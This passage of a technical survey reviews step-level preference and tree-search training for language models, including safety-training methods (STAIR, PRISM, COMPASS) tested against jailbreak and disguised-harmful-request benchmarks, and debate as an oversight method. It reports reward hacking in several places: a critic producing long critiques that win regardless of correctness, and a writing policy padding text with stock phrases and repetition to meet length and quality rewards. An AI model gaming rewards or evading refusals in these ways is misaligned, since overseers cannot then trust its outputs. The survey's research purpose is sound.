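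GRPO's results also count against the idea that good training needs step-level labels. GRPO used only the correctness of each final answer, and Xiong and colleagues limited its solutions to 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 to save memory. It still performed about as well as training on step-level pairs. Xiong and colleagues prefer the step-level method partly for the practical reason that long GRPO runs take so much memory and computation.

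### When a model judges its own steps

Both of these searches label a step by what happens after it. LongDPO instead has a judge rate the text as it stands. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which the policy writes six candidates for each step, compares them in pairs and ranks them by number of wins. It then trains on the best and worst candidates, and continues from the best. The baseline is an earlier self-rewarding method that judges complete answers.

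After three rounds of preference training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7 percent on six mathematics benchmarks with step-level preferences and 53.1 percent with the baseline, which judged complete answers. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the averages were 60.6 and 55.8 percent. The larger model had averaged 57.1 percent before the baseline training, which therefore made it slightly worse.

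Most of this gap comes from two small benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and AMC 2023 appears to have 40, since its scores move in steps of 2.5 points. With the 72B model, the step-level version solved three more AIME problems and six more AMC problems. On the other four benchmarks, it scored an average of 1.5 points higher with the 7B model and 0.9 points higher with the 72B model.

Another difference is that the step-level version compares candidates side by side, while the earlier method assigns scores. The paper found scoring less consistent for long solutions, so a baseline that compared complete solutions side by side might have done better.

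### Code, retrieval and planning

Parts of an answer can also be graded in code, where tests can show which functions in a program work. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) used such tests to train a model on the same pool of programs as a DPO baseline, which paired passing programs with failing ones. The function-level version scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher on four of seven measures and the same on the other three. These small gains may not come from the finer labels, because the function-level version also used a different loss, which learns from individually labelled programs and so can include programs that can't be paired.

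Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search for documents while answering a question. They used DPO on about 13,000 step-level pairs from a tree search. With far less data, the model outperformed Search-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning on 90,000 questions and rewarded only for correct final answers. But the training algorithms also differ, and GPT-4o wrote the steps in the search tree, so the model could learn from a much stronger system's behaviour as well as from the step-level labels.

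*MCTS-EP* (2025) comes closer to separating the effect of the text a search finds from the effect of the preference pairs built from it. It trains an agent to plan physical tasks, first by fine-tuning on successful action sequences from the tree, then with DPO on preference pairs from the same tree. The complete method succeeded in 87 percent of tasks. Without fine-tuning on the successful sequences, the rate fell to 53 percent. Without DPO, it stayed at 87 percent, but the agent needed an average of 11.8 actions instead of 9.9. In this experiment, the search was valuable mainly as a source of good examples.

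## Step-level preference data in safety and oversight training

Searches over essays or mathematics problems aim only for a better answer, while safety training aims for a model that helps with ordinary requests and does not help anyone do serious harm. These two aims conflict on dangerous requests, where a clear and detailed answer is worse than a vague one. A search that rewarded only helpfulness would pass high scores back to the steps that a developer most wants to discourage.

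### One reward for two aims

In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, to reason about a request before answering or refusing it. GPT-4o first wrote step-by-step answers to nearly 20,000 requests, marking each titled step and the final answer. Fine-tuning on these taught the models the format. A tree search with rollouts then made 200 passes per request and tried four alternative next steps at each expansion. At the end of a rollout, the model rated its own final answer as safe or unsafe, and from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The software rescaled both ratings to a range of −1 to 1, combined them into one reward and passed it back up the tree.

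If $S$ is the safety rating and $H$ the helpfulness rating, the reward is

$$R = S \cdot H + 2S = S(H+2)$$

Since $H$ is never below −1, $H+2$ is always between 1 and 3. The reward therefore has the same sign as $S$, so every safe answer scores above zero and every unsafe one below it. The safety rating has only two values, which gives four corner cases:

| Final answer | $S$ | $H$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
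| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe and unhelpful | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe and unhelpful | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe and helpful | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Helpfulness counts against an unsafe answer because $S$ multiplies $H$. This makes sense because a useless answer to a dangerous request does little damage, while a competent one may do a lot. The simpler sum $H+S$ fails because it gives zero both to a safe, unhelpful answer and to an unsafe, helpful one. The product $S \cdot H$ alone is worse because it ranks an unsafe, unhelpful answer above a safe, unhelpful one.

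Zhang and colleagues derive the formula from three requirements. Safe answers must beat unsafe ones, helpfulness must raise the reward of safe answers and lower that of unsafe ones, and the reward must reduce to an ordinary single score when one of the two ratings is held at a suitable constant. They assume that the effect of helpfulness depends only on safety, so $\partial R/\partial H = F(S)$ and

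$$R = F(S)\,H + G(S)$$

The third requirement says that at some fixed helpfulness $C_2$, the reward must change one for one with $S$. This means that $F(S)\,C_2 + G(S) = S + c$ for some constant $c$, and substituting for $G$ gives

$$R = F(S)\,(H - C_2) + S + c$$

With $F(S) = S$, $C_2 = -1$ and $c = 0$, this becomes $S(H+1) + S = S \cdot H + 2S$. If every answer to a request is safe, the reward is $H + 2$, and the search behaves exactly as it would with helpfulness alone. The coefficient 2 in the $2S$ term is a choice, since with $F(S) = S$ any coefficient above 1 and up to 2 meets all three requirements.

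The guarantee covers finished answers but not the steps that lead to them, because a step's value is an average over the answers it leads to. Suppose one step leads to a safe, helpful answer 80 percent of the time and an unsafe, helpful one 20 percent of the time. Its value is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. A sibling that always leads to a safe, unhelpful answer has a value of 1, so the search ranks the riskier step higher, as it would whenever the risk of an unsafe answer is below one in three. This should matter most for borderline requests, such as questions about drug doses, where both kinds of answer are likely.

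The software pairs sibling steps only if the gap between their values exceeds one threshold and the better step's value exceeds another. These thresholds exclude near-ties and weak winners, which LongDPO has to accept or rewrite. The model trains on the remaining pairs with the step-level DPO loss, then generates new trees for the next of three rounds.

### How much the trees contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested safety mainly with StrongReject, a set of harmful requests that they disguised to get past a model's refusals. GPT-4o graded the answers, and a goodness score of 1 means the model gave no harmful help. AlpacaEval measured general helpfulness as the win rate against GPT-4.

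| Training | Llama, goodness | Qwen, goodness | Llama, AlpacaEval (%) | Qwen, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.38 | 25.6 | 20.1 |
| DPO on complete answers | 0.51 | 0.50 | 15.3 | 11.5 |
| SACPO, the best baseline | 0.73 | 0.56 | 20.4 | 17.0 |
| Fine-tuning on marked steps | 0.65 | 0.74 | 31.2 | 20.3 |
| Full STAIR | **0.88** | **0.85** | **38.7** | **26.3** |

SACPO applies DPO in two stages to balance the two aims. STAIR beats it by 0.15 with Llama, and improves general helpfulness where both baselines reduce it. But fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning, before any tree search, accounts for about half of Llama's total gain in goodness and three quarters of Qwen's. In the later rounds, Llama's score on a test of privacy awareness fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third, and Qwen's fell from 0.86 after the second to 0.76.

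STAIR includes the comparison that LongDPO lacks. Starting from the fine-tuned Llama model, one version trained on step-level pairs and another on pairs of complete answers from the same search trees, with the same number of training examples:

| Further training | StrongReject goodness | XsTest refusals (%) | GSM8K (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.654 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 31.2 |
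| Fine-tuning on complete answers | 0.622 | 87.0 | 85.3 | 28.1 |
| DPO on complete answers | 0.666 | 92.5 | 86.5 | 32.9 |
| DPO on steps | **0.696** | **94.0** | **86.8** | **34.5** |

XsTest measures refusals of openly harmful requests. Step-level pairs did best on all four tests, but the differences are small. The text came from the same trees, so better text from the search can't be the whole explanation. StrongReject has 313 requests, and two disguises of each would make 626 answers. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference of 0.029 in goodness is little more than one standard error. The 1.5-point difference on XsTest amounts to three requests if, as the scores suggest, the test had 200 requests.

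Growing fresh trees made five times as much difference as the choice between steps and complete answers. The model's goodness reached 0.880 when it spread the requests over three rounds and grew new trees each time, compared with 0.734 when it trained on data from all the requests in a single round. Training three times as long on the first batch gave only 0.675, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

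### Keeping safety scores local

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *PRISM* that a search shouldn't lower a sound step's score because a bad answer follows it. Their method trains models that take both images and text, and splits each response into four marked stages: the request, a description of the image, reasoning about the two together, and the answer. Danger may become apparent at any stage, including when a text and an image that each look harmless are harmful together.

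GPT-4o scores the safety of each stage, and that score stays where it is. It also scores helpfulness by comparing a stage with a reference answer, and only this score goes back up the tree. The team tested the design on the model Qwen2-VL:

| Training | Successful attacks, JailbreakV (%) | Successful attacks, MIS (%) | Helpfulness, MM-Vet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 13.2 | 30.1 | 38.5 |
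| Step-level DPO without a tree | 7.8 | 6.9 | 33.0 |
| Tree, safety passed back | 5.1 | 11.0 | 43.1 |
| Tree, safety kept local | **0.38** | **6.0** | **48.9** |

Keeping safety local did better on every measure, though the model's helpfulness was still below the 54.4 it had before any safety training.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to unfair blame. In a large enough search, though, passing safety scores back to earlier steps would be fair, because a step would get a low average only if it really made unsafe answers more likely. Their search is small. With three candidates at each stage, the third stage can have 27 nodes, and 200 passes give each about seven on average. A few unlucky continuations can then determine which step is rejected. The advantage of local scores may therefore shrink as the number of passes grows.

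They also reimplemented STAIR and trained both it and PRISM on the same 1,000 examples. On the harder part of MIS, 33.2 percent of attacks succeeded against STAIR and 13.0 percent against PRISM. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local scores, because PRISM also has a separate stage for describing the image, while STAIR's developers designed it for text alone.

### Pairs at the first risky action

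Local scores miss steps that look harmless but lead to harm. Such steps are common in search agents, which are models that query a search engine, extract evidence from the results and repeat this until they can answer. An agent may give an answer that the underlying model would have refused to give if asked directly. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the harm of the final answer against every action before it.

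The tree search is designed to find failures, so a high value means high risk. A scoring model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rates the risk of each intermediate action and the harm in each final answer. If the final answer scores at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the software builds pairs at three places: the first action whose backed-up score is at least 0.7, the action after it, and the final answer. On a path with backed-up scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9, it builds pairs at the third, fourth and fifth actions. The first two produce no pairs, so training doesn't penalize the agent for them. If a path ends harmlessly, the software still builds a pair at the first action that the scoring model itself rated at 0.7 or more.

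In each pair, the agent's own action is the rejected text. To produce the chosen text, the model reads the history and the risky action, identifies the danger and writes a safer action of the same kind, such as a different query. LongDPO's policy, by contrast, doesn't see the passage it replaces. A drawback is that the policy may partly learn to imitate the style of the rewrites, since all the chosen texts come from the same rewriting prompt.

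Shen and colleagues compared three ways of training a Qwen2.5-7B agent. The table averages their results over three sets of harmful requests and three sets of ordinary questions:

| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Ordinary questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 28.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen texts | **12.7** | 25.5 |
| DPO with pairs at the final answer only | 26.3 | 30.4 |
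| COMPASS | 18.0 | **35.3** |

The COMPASS paper says that COMPASS consistently outperforms both alternatives, but simple fine-tuning produced fewer harmful answers than COMPASS on two of the three sets. COMPASS balances safety and usefulness better, because the fine-tuned agent was worse at ordinary questions than the untrained one.

A final-answer pair is also a step-level pair, taken at the last step, because both of its texts follow the same searches. Comparing against final-answer pairs therefore doesn't test steps against complete responses. The result suggests that pairs from earlier steps help, although the improvement may simply come from training on more safety data.

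The search worked slightly better with the scoring model's risk estimates. Without them, the rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0 to 21.3 percent, and collecting the data took 23.8 GPU hours instead of 15.7.

Comparisons of complete agent runs can also teach a model when to stop. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compared whole runs in pairs, so it could prefer an early refusal to a late one. The agent trained with these comparisons refused 87 percent of harmful tasks, while the agent trained with a single score for each run refused 79 percent. None of the agents in that comparison were trained with step-level pairs.

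### Branching rollouts in debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a small tree of this kind to study oversight, the problem of supervising a model that knows more than its judge. They studied debate, in which two copies of a model defend different answers to a question and a judge decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, hoping that each debater would expose the other's mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

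Each debate had two turns, and the software chose one debater as the target. On its first turn, the target gave two alternative speeches, splitting the debate into two branches. On its second turn, it gave two in each branch, producing four transcripts. The opponent gave only one speech per turn in each branch.

The judge read each transcript and assigned a confidence to the target's answer. A first-turn speech's score was the average confidence across the two transcripts that began with it. For example, if the confidence was 0.8 and 0.6 in the transcripts that began with speech A, and 0.5 and 0.3 in those that began with speech B, then speech A scored 0.7 and speech B scored 0.4. A second-turn speech appeared in only one transcript, so its score was the confidence for that transcript. Each debate gave three preference pairs, one from the first turn and two from the second.

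Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the gap between the two scores, $\Delta$, which ordinary DPO ignores. They set the target probability that the better speech wins to $\sigma(7\,\Delta)$, which in the example is 89 percent for the first-turn pair and 80 percent for each second-turn pair. Two models trained with other graded targets won 71 and 67 percent of debates against a model trained with binary labels, but narrowly lost to the model trained with $\sigma(7\,\Delta)$.

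Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although neither the debaters nor the judge were told which answers were correct during this stage. The baseline was a "consultant" trained to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. Better consultants didn't make the judge more accurate. Refutation, the expected mechanism, seems to have contributed little to the gain from debate, since single-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, produced equally accurate judgments. Most of the benefit came from the judge seeing evidence for both answers together.

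Later results are mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without training on programming and logic problems. A critic raised the judge's F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rebuttals again made no measurable difference. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast stated in its title, which is discouraging for methods that use weaker models as judges.

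*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a similar form of branching for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The software picks a random turn, keeps everything before it fixed, and samples several responses. One model plays both solver and critic, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers. Critiques had to be limited to 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, they grew long and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong.

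### What a policy inherits from its judge

STAIR's policy rates its own answers, so it can't learn to avoid a harm that it doesn't recognise. The reward formula magnifies such mistakes when the answer is helpful. Wrongly rating an unsafe answer as safe changes the reward from −3 to 3 if the answer is helpful, but only from −1 to 1 if it is unhelpful. Occasional mistakes do limited damage. If the model misses the danger with probability $e$, the average reward of an unsafe, helpful answer is $6e - 3$, which exceeds the 1 for a safe, unhelpful answer only when $e$ is above two thirds. Consistently missing a type of harm is far worse, because the search then favours the most helpful version of the harmful answer. GPT-4o's grades show that the self-ratings were useful overall, but Zhang and colleagues don't report checking them against human ratings.

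PRISM reduces this risk by giving GPT-4o the human-labelled type of danger in each request and the relevant policy. Pairs of judge models from three companies agreed on 88.5 to 97.1 percent of PRISM's preference pairs. This agreement is high, but the software had already discarded pairs with small gaps, and judges with similar training may share the same errors.

For COMPASS, five researchers rated 48 of the agent's intermediate states. In 85 percent of cases, they agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on whether a state was above the risk threshold. They considered 30 percent of the states that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored just above the threshold not to be high-risk, so some rejected actions in the training data were probably acceptable. The measured harm rate also depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini found 18.0 percent of the trained agent's answers harmful, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 27.8 percent. Both judges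 still ranked COMPASS ahead of the other agents.

Training against an opponent seems to limit how much a policy learns about one judge's weaknesses. Arnesen and colleagues gave a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, speeches by models from different stages of training. The models' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Debaters had also learned to quote more from the story, while consultants mostly repeated their earlier quotations.

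Kenton and colleagues could observe the problem because they used mathematics questions with known answers, which they kept out of the judge-based training. Without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. In a task without known answers, a developer would see only the rising reward and couldn't tell when to stop training.

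## Using tree scores as reinforcement learning rewards

During reinforcement learning, a developer can have the policy generate a search tree for a request, train it on the scores of the sibling branches, and then discard the tree instead of storing it in a dataset. The training text then always comes from a recent version of the policy, and the update can use every sibling instead of one chosen and one rejected step.

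### Group-relative policy optimization

Most of this work builds on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each request, the policy writes a group of $G$ complete answers, often eight, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

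If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and those in answers with negative advantages less likely, but limits how much one update can change a token's probability. All the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so GRPO has the same weakness as a single preference label on 5,000 words. A group in which every answer fails also provides no training signal, because every reward equals the mean.

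### From final rewards to a score for each step

A tree can give each step its own advantage. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRPO*, have the policy write eight candidates for each step of up to 384 tokens, to a depth of three. A program checks the final answers, and every earlier step gets the average reward of its children. The advantage then compares a step's reward $R$ with the mean $\mu$ of its sibling group:

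$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Suppose the policy writes three first steps for a mathematics problem and finishes each of them in four ways. Four of the twelve answers are correct:

| First step | Correct answers | Reward | Advantage of first step | Advantage of a correct ending | Advantage of a wrong ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +1.88 | +1.33 | −4.00 |
| B | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.38 | +4.00 | −1.33 |
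| C | 0 of 4 | 0 | −1.50 | – | 0 |

GRPO on the same twelve answers would give every token in the one wrong answer that begins with A an advantage of −0.71. The tree rewards that answer's first step, which usually leads to success, and penalises only the ending. In the correct answer that begins with B, the tree slightly penalises the first step and strongly rewards the ending that still reached the right answer. The endings under C have equal rewards, so they provide no training signal, and TreeRPO drops any sibling group whose rewards differ by 0.1 or less. A step-level pair from the first layer would contrast A with C and leave out B.

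Yang and colleagues changed GRPO's advantage formula because dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences between rewards. GRPO gives advantages of ±1 both for rewards of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 and for rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their method, TreeRPO, divides by $\mu(1-\mu)$ instead, where $\mu$ is the mean reward, which gives ±0.04 in the first case and ±2 in the second. They say this preserves GRPO's scale, but $\mu(1-\mu)$ is the variance of a reward that is always 0 or 1, not its standard deviation, so TreeRPO's advantages in the second case are twice as large as GRPO's.

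*TreeRPO* reports an average accuracy of 35.5 percent on four mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.9 points above GRPO, with answers 18 percent shorter. But TreeRPO could sample about 24 times as many tokens per problem. GRPO sampled eight answers of up to 1,152 tokens each, at most 9,216 in total, while a full tree has 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 steps and up to about 224,000 tokens. GRPO with more samples might have closed some of the gap.

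*TreeRL* (2025) instead combines two comparisons of a step's value, one with the average of the whole tree and one with its parent's value. The correct ending under B would be 0.67 above the tree's average and 0.75 above its parent.

### Trees and independent samples at equal cost

Ji, Ma and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their method, Tree-GRPO, trains agents that answer questions with a search engine. Each step consists of a thought, a search query and the results. The policy first completes $M$ independent runs for a question, each of which starts a tree. It then continues from $N$ randomly chosen steps in each tree, reaching a new final answer each time.

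A continuation from a random step costs about half as much as a complete run. Eight trees with two extra branches each therefore cost about as much as 8 + 16/2 = 16 complete runs, but they contain 24 final answers. (The printed cost formula leaves out a factor of $M$ in its second term, but the budgets in the experiments include it.)

Tree-GRPO computes two advantages for each run, one relative to the runs in its own tree and one relative to all the runs for the question, and adds them. Suppose three equally long runs in one tree have rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Their advantages within the tree are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, which sum to zero. The three updates to any steps that all three runs share therefore cancel, as a shared prefix does in step-level DPO. The policy learns whether those shared steps were good only from the comparison with other trees.

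The team tested the method on four sets of multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The ranges cover different tree shapes:

| Budget per question, in complete runs | Independent runs (%) | Trees (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 35.1 to 36.4 |
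| 16 | 33.9 | 36.1 to 37.3 |

Trees did better than independent runs at every budget, and trees with a budget of 4 beat independent runs with a budget of 16. On questions that usually need only one search, the advantage at the largest budget was at most half a point, because assigning credit within such a short run helps little.

Trees contain more final answers than independent runs, and they also allow siblings to be compared. Ji and colleagues separated the two effects by training on trees without the comparison within each tree. At a budget of 4, the average score rose from 31.8 percent with independent runs to 33.8 with the extra answers alone, and to 36.8 with both. But more than half of the last 3-point gain came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. On the three larger sets, the extra answers added 2.6 points on average and the comparison added 1.8. At a budget of 8, they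 added 2.5 and 1.3. Comparing siblings seems to help, but less than the extra answers do.

Training with only the comparison inside each tree collapsed at the budget of 4, where a tree has just three runs. Letting branches start at any token, instead of only between complete steps, lowered the average to 22.2 percent, well below ordinary GRPO. This suggests that arbitrary boundaries, such as LongDPO's limit of 2,048 tokens, may hurt results, although TreeRPO also cuts steps by length and still improved on GRPO in mathematics.

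### How close this is to step-level DPO

According to the abstract of Ji and colleagues' paper, optimising within a tree is equivalent to step-level preference learning. The proof shows something narrower. It assumes that a partial response has only two possible continuations, a winner with reward 1 and a loser with reward 0, whose probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$ add up to one. It also sets $\beta$ to 1, leaves out DPO's reference model, and uses the reward minus its expected value as the advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation. The two updates are then

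$$\text{DPO: } p_l\,\big(\nabla \ln p_w - \nabla \ln p_l\big), \qquad \text{tree: } p_w\,p_l\,\big(\nabla \ln p_w - \nabla \ln p_l\big)$$

where $\nabla$ is the direction of change in the parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The directions are the same, but the sizes differ. If the winner has a probability of 10 percent, the weights are 0.9 for DPO and 0.09 for the tree, so DPO pushes ten times as hard towards a good continuation that the policy rarely writes. At 90 percent, they are 0.1 and 0.09.

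With only two continuations, however, the shared direction is almost inevitable. Raising the winner's probability lowers the loser's by the same amount, so any method that favours the winner moves the parameters the same way. Real text has a vast number of possible continuations, and a DPO pair compares just two. The result is a useful analogy, but it doesn't show that the methods would train the same policy.

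### Critiques for trees in which everything fails

Tree rewards share GRPO's blind spot. If no branch reaches a correct answer, every advantage is zero, and the hardest problems teach the policy nothing. Singh, Dahiya and Goyal (2026), in *CATPO*, use critiques to rescue such trees:

1. The software looks for the shallowest step whose continuations all fail.
2. The policy reads the problem and its own partial solution up to that step, and writes a critique that identifies the error.
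3. The policy reads the critique as well and writes four new continuations.
4. A program checks their answers, and the software grafts them onto the tree as additional children of the failed step.
5. The software recalculates the rewards and advantages.

If every solution in a tree fails, the first rule, read literally, always selects the root, which has no partial solution to criticise. The software presumably starts one layer below the root.

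The automatic check in step 4 gives a bad rewrite a reward of zero, whereas LongDPO has no such check and can use a bad rewrite as a chosen example. As in LongDPO, though, the policy writes the new text with advice in its prompt, and the paper describes no correction for that advice when training on the text. The new continuation also follows the faulty partial solution, so the policy may learn to recover from a mistake more than to avoid it.

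CATPO also gives more weight to informative trees. If $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers and $\rho$ is the correlation between the policy's log-probabilities for the steps and their rewards, a tree's score is

$$F = \hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,(1-\rho^2)$$

The score is highest when half the answers are correct and the policy's confidence doesn't predict which branches succeed. The example tree with four correct answers out of twelve would score 0.17 if $\rho$ were 0.5. CATPO multiplies each tree's updates by the tree's score divided by the average score in the batch.

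The results are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Benchmark | GRPO (%) | TreeRPO (%) | CATPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.8 | 16.8 | 20.3 |
| MATH-500 | 67.9 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 30.9 | 33.1 |
| MinervaMath | 20.5 | 24.0 | 24.8 |
| Average | 32.7 | 35.6 | 37.5 |

Almost half of CATPO's 1.9-point advantage over TreeRPO comes from AIME, which has 30 problems. The gaps between TreeRPO and GRPO match those in the TreeRPO paper to within a tenth of a point on every benchmark, so the baselines may be older results rather than new runs under the same conditions.

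Singh and colleagues don't report a training run without the critiques, or one without the weights, so the gain could come from either. They tested the critiques outside training, on failed trees from a sample of 100 problems. Grafting raised the score $F$ in 88.1 percent of these trees, which they interpret as adding at least one correct branch. But the test has no control in which the policy writes four more continuations without a critique. Some of those continuations would probably succeed too, especially since a tree can count as failed when up to about 5 percent of its answers are correct.

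Reinforcement learning can also use critiques without a tree. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (2025) trains a policy on both its first answers and its revisions after a critique. In its experiments, models whose progress had stalled under numerical rewards could still correct failed solutions when given a critique.

### Judged answers in long-form writing

All of these tree methods rely on answers that a program can check. For essays and stories, researchers have mostly given up tree search and trained models on judgements of complete answers.

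Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO on answers of up to 14,000 tokens. Each answer gets three rewards:

- **Length.** A model estimates a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. An answer within the range gets 1, and an answer of 1,800 words gets 1,800/2,700 = 0.67. Answers above the range also lose points.
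- **Writing quality.** A 72-billion-parameter reward model, which the team trained on human preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, scores the whole text.
- **Format.** The answer must have one planning section and one final text, and it loses points for repetition.

The software calculates an advantage from each reward separately and averages the three, so that a reward with a larger numerical range can't dominate. The final model also had extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, and writes a plan before each answer. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of these additions on WritingBench and on Arena-Write, their own set of 100 tasks. Arena-Write uses Elo ratings, which come from wins and losses against other models:

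| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench (1–10) | Arena-Write (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on synthetic long texts | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning, no plan | 8.04 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning with a plan | 8.12 | 1221 |
| The same after extra pretraining | **8.69** | **1447** |

The full model scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, which got 8.55 on WritingBench and 1343 on Arena-Write. But reinforcement learning without the extra pretraining was only 0.04 points better than fine-tuning on WritingBench. The difference was larger on Arena-Write, but that result calls for some caution because the benchmark's judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is also the model the team built the writing reward from. Human annotators also preferred the full model to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, though they declared more ties than the automatic judge.

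The policy also learned to exploit its rewards. It began stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", inserted impressive words without adding meaning, and repeated passages with small changes to reach the required length.

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces separate scores with comparisons. The policy writes a complete answer, and a judge model compares it with a reference answer from another model or from an earlier version of the policy. The policy gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Its answer always comes second in the prompt, where judges tend to score answers lower, so it has to be clearly better to win. Each request has several references in order of quality, and after each win the policy faces the next one. The team also selected requests on which other models had beaten the policy by a wide margin, since these left the most room for improvement.

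Reinforcement learning started from models already fine-tuned for writing. Average scores on three writing benchmarks rose from 82.2 to 84.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 86.0 to 88.5 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 84.0 to 87.3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. More fine-tuning on the reference answers hardly changed the averages of the two smaller models. In a separate test on WritingBench, training with comparisons gave a score of 87.0 out of 100, compared with 84.5 for training with separate scores and 83.7 without reinforcement learning.

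*Writing-RL* also indirectly tests whether finer-grained credit helps. Its main runs use PPO, which trains a second network to predict the final reward from each point in the text and so gives tokens different advantages, while GRPO gives every token in a text the same advantage. The Qwen model averaged 84.49 with PPO and 84.51 with GRPO. Either finer-grained credit adds little in long-form writing, or the second network predicted the rewards too poorly to provide it.

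Neither paper compares its method with step-level pairs. *LongWriter-Zero* reports LongBench-Write quality scores of 88.4 for its own model and 85.4 for a DPO model trained on complete answers. LongDPO scored close to 88.4 with much smaller policies, but the two evaluations are not comparable, since their scores for LongDPO's starting Llama model differ by about three points.

### What later methods kept

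The parts of LongDPO have ended up in separate lines of research:

| Part of LongDPO | Tree-based reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of partial responses | Kept | Dropped |
| Judge's scores for unfinished text | Mostly replaced by checks of final answers | Replaced by judgements of complete answers |
| Critiques and rewrites | Kept in CATPO | Dropped |
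| Memory pool | Dropped | Dropped |
| Stored pairs and DPO | Replaced by advantages on fresh text | Replaced by advantages on fresh text |

*EPIG-Tree* (September 2026) describes algorithms such as GRPO as central to training models to reason, and treats where to branch as an open question.

Several methods for agents use trees, but not all use them for step-level credit. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) grows one tree per request and compares each branch with its siblings. *ClawGym II* (2026) also keeps a tree of each agent's work, but its GRPO version gives each complete run a single advantage and passes no signal between sibling branches. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses a judge or a process reward model to rate unfinished work and cut off weak branches. Of these methods, it is the closest to LongDPO's search. With the judge, keeping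 the discarded branches as negative examples raised the share of tasks solved from 23.4 to 26.0 percent.

Baselines have also improved. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a GRPO baseline that uses the compute equivalent of the method's extra continuations for additional complete runs. The TreeRPO comparison lacked this control.

Developers of new methods for writing tasks have put more effort into the criteria for judging text than into judging smaller units of it. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) bases its rewards on tournaments within a group of answers, using five to seven criteria written for each request before training. *Writer-R1* (2026) also generates criteria, and uses them both to calculate rewards and to guide the policy as it writes. This guidance resembles LongDPO's suggestions, but comes before the first draft. All of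 these are research systems, so they don't show which methods the developers of commercial models use.
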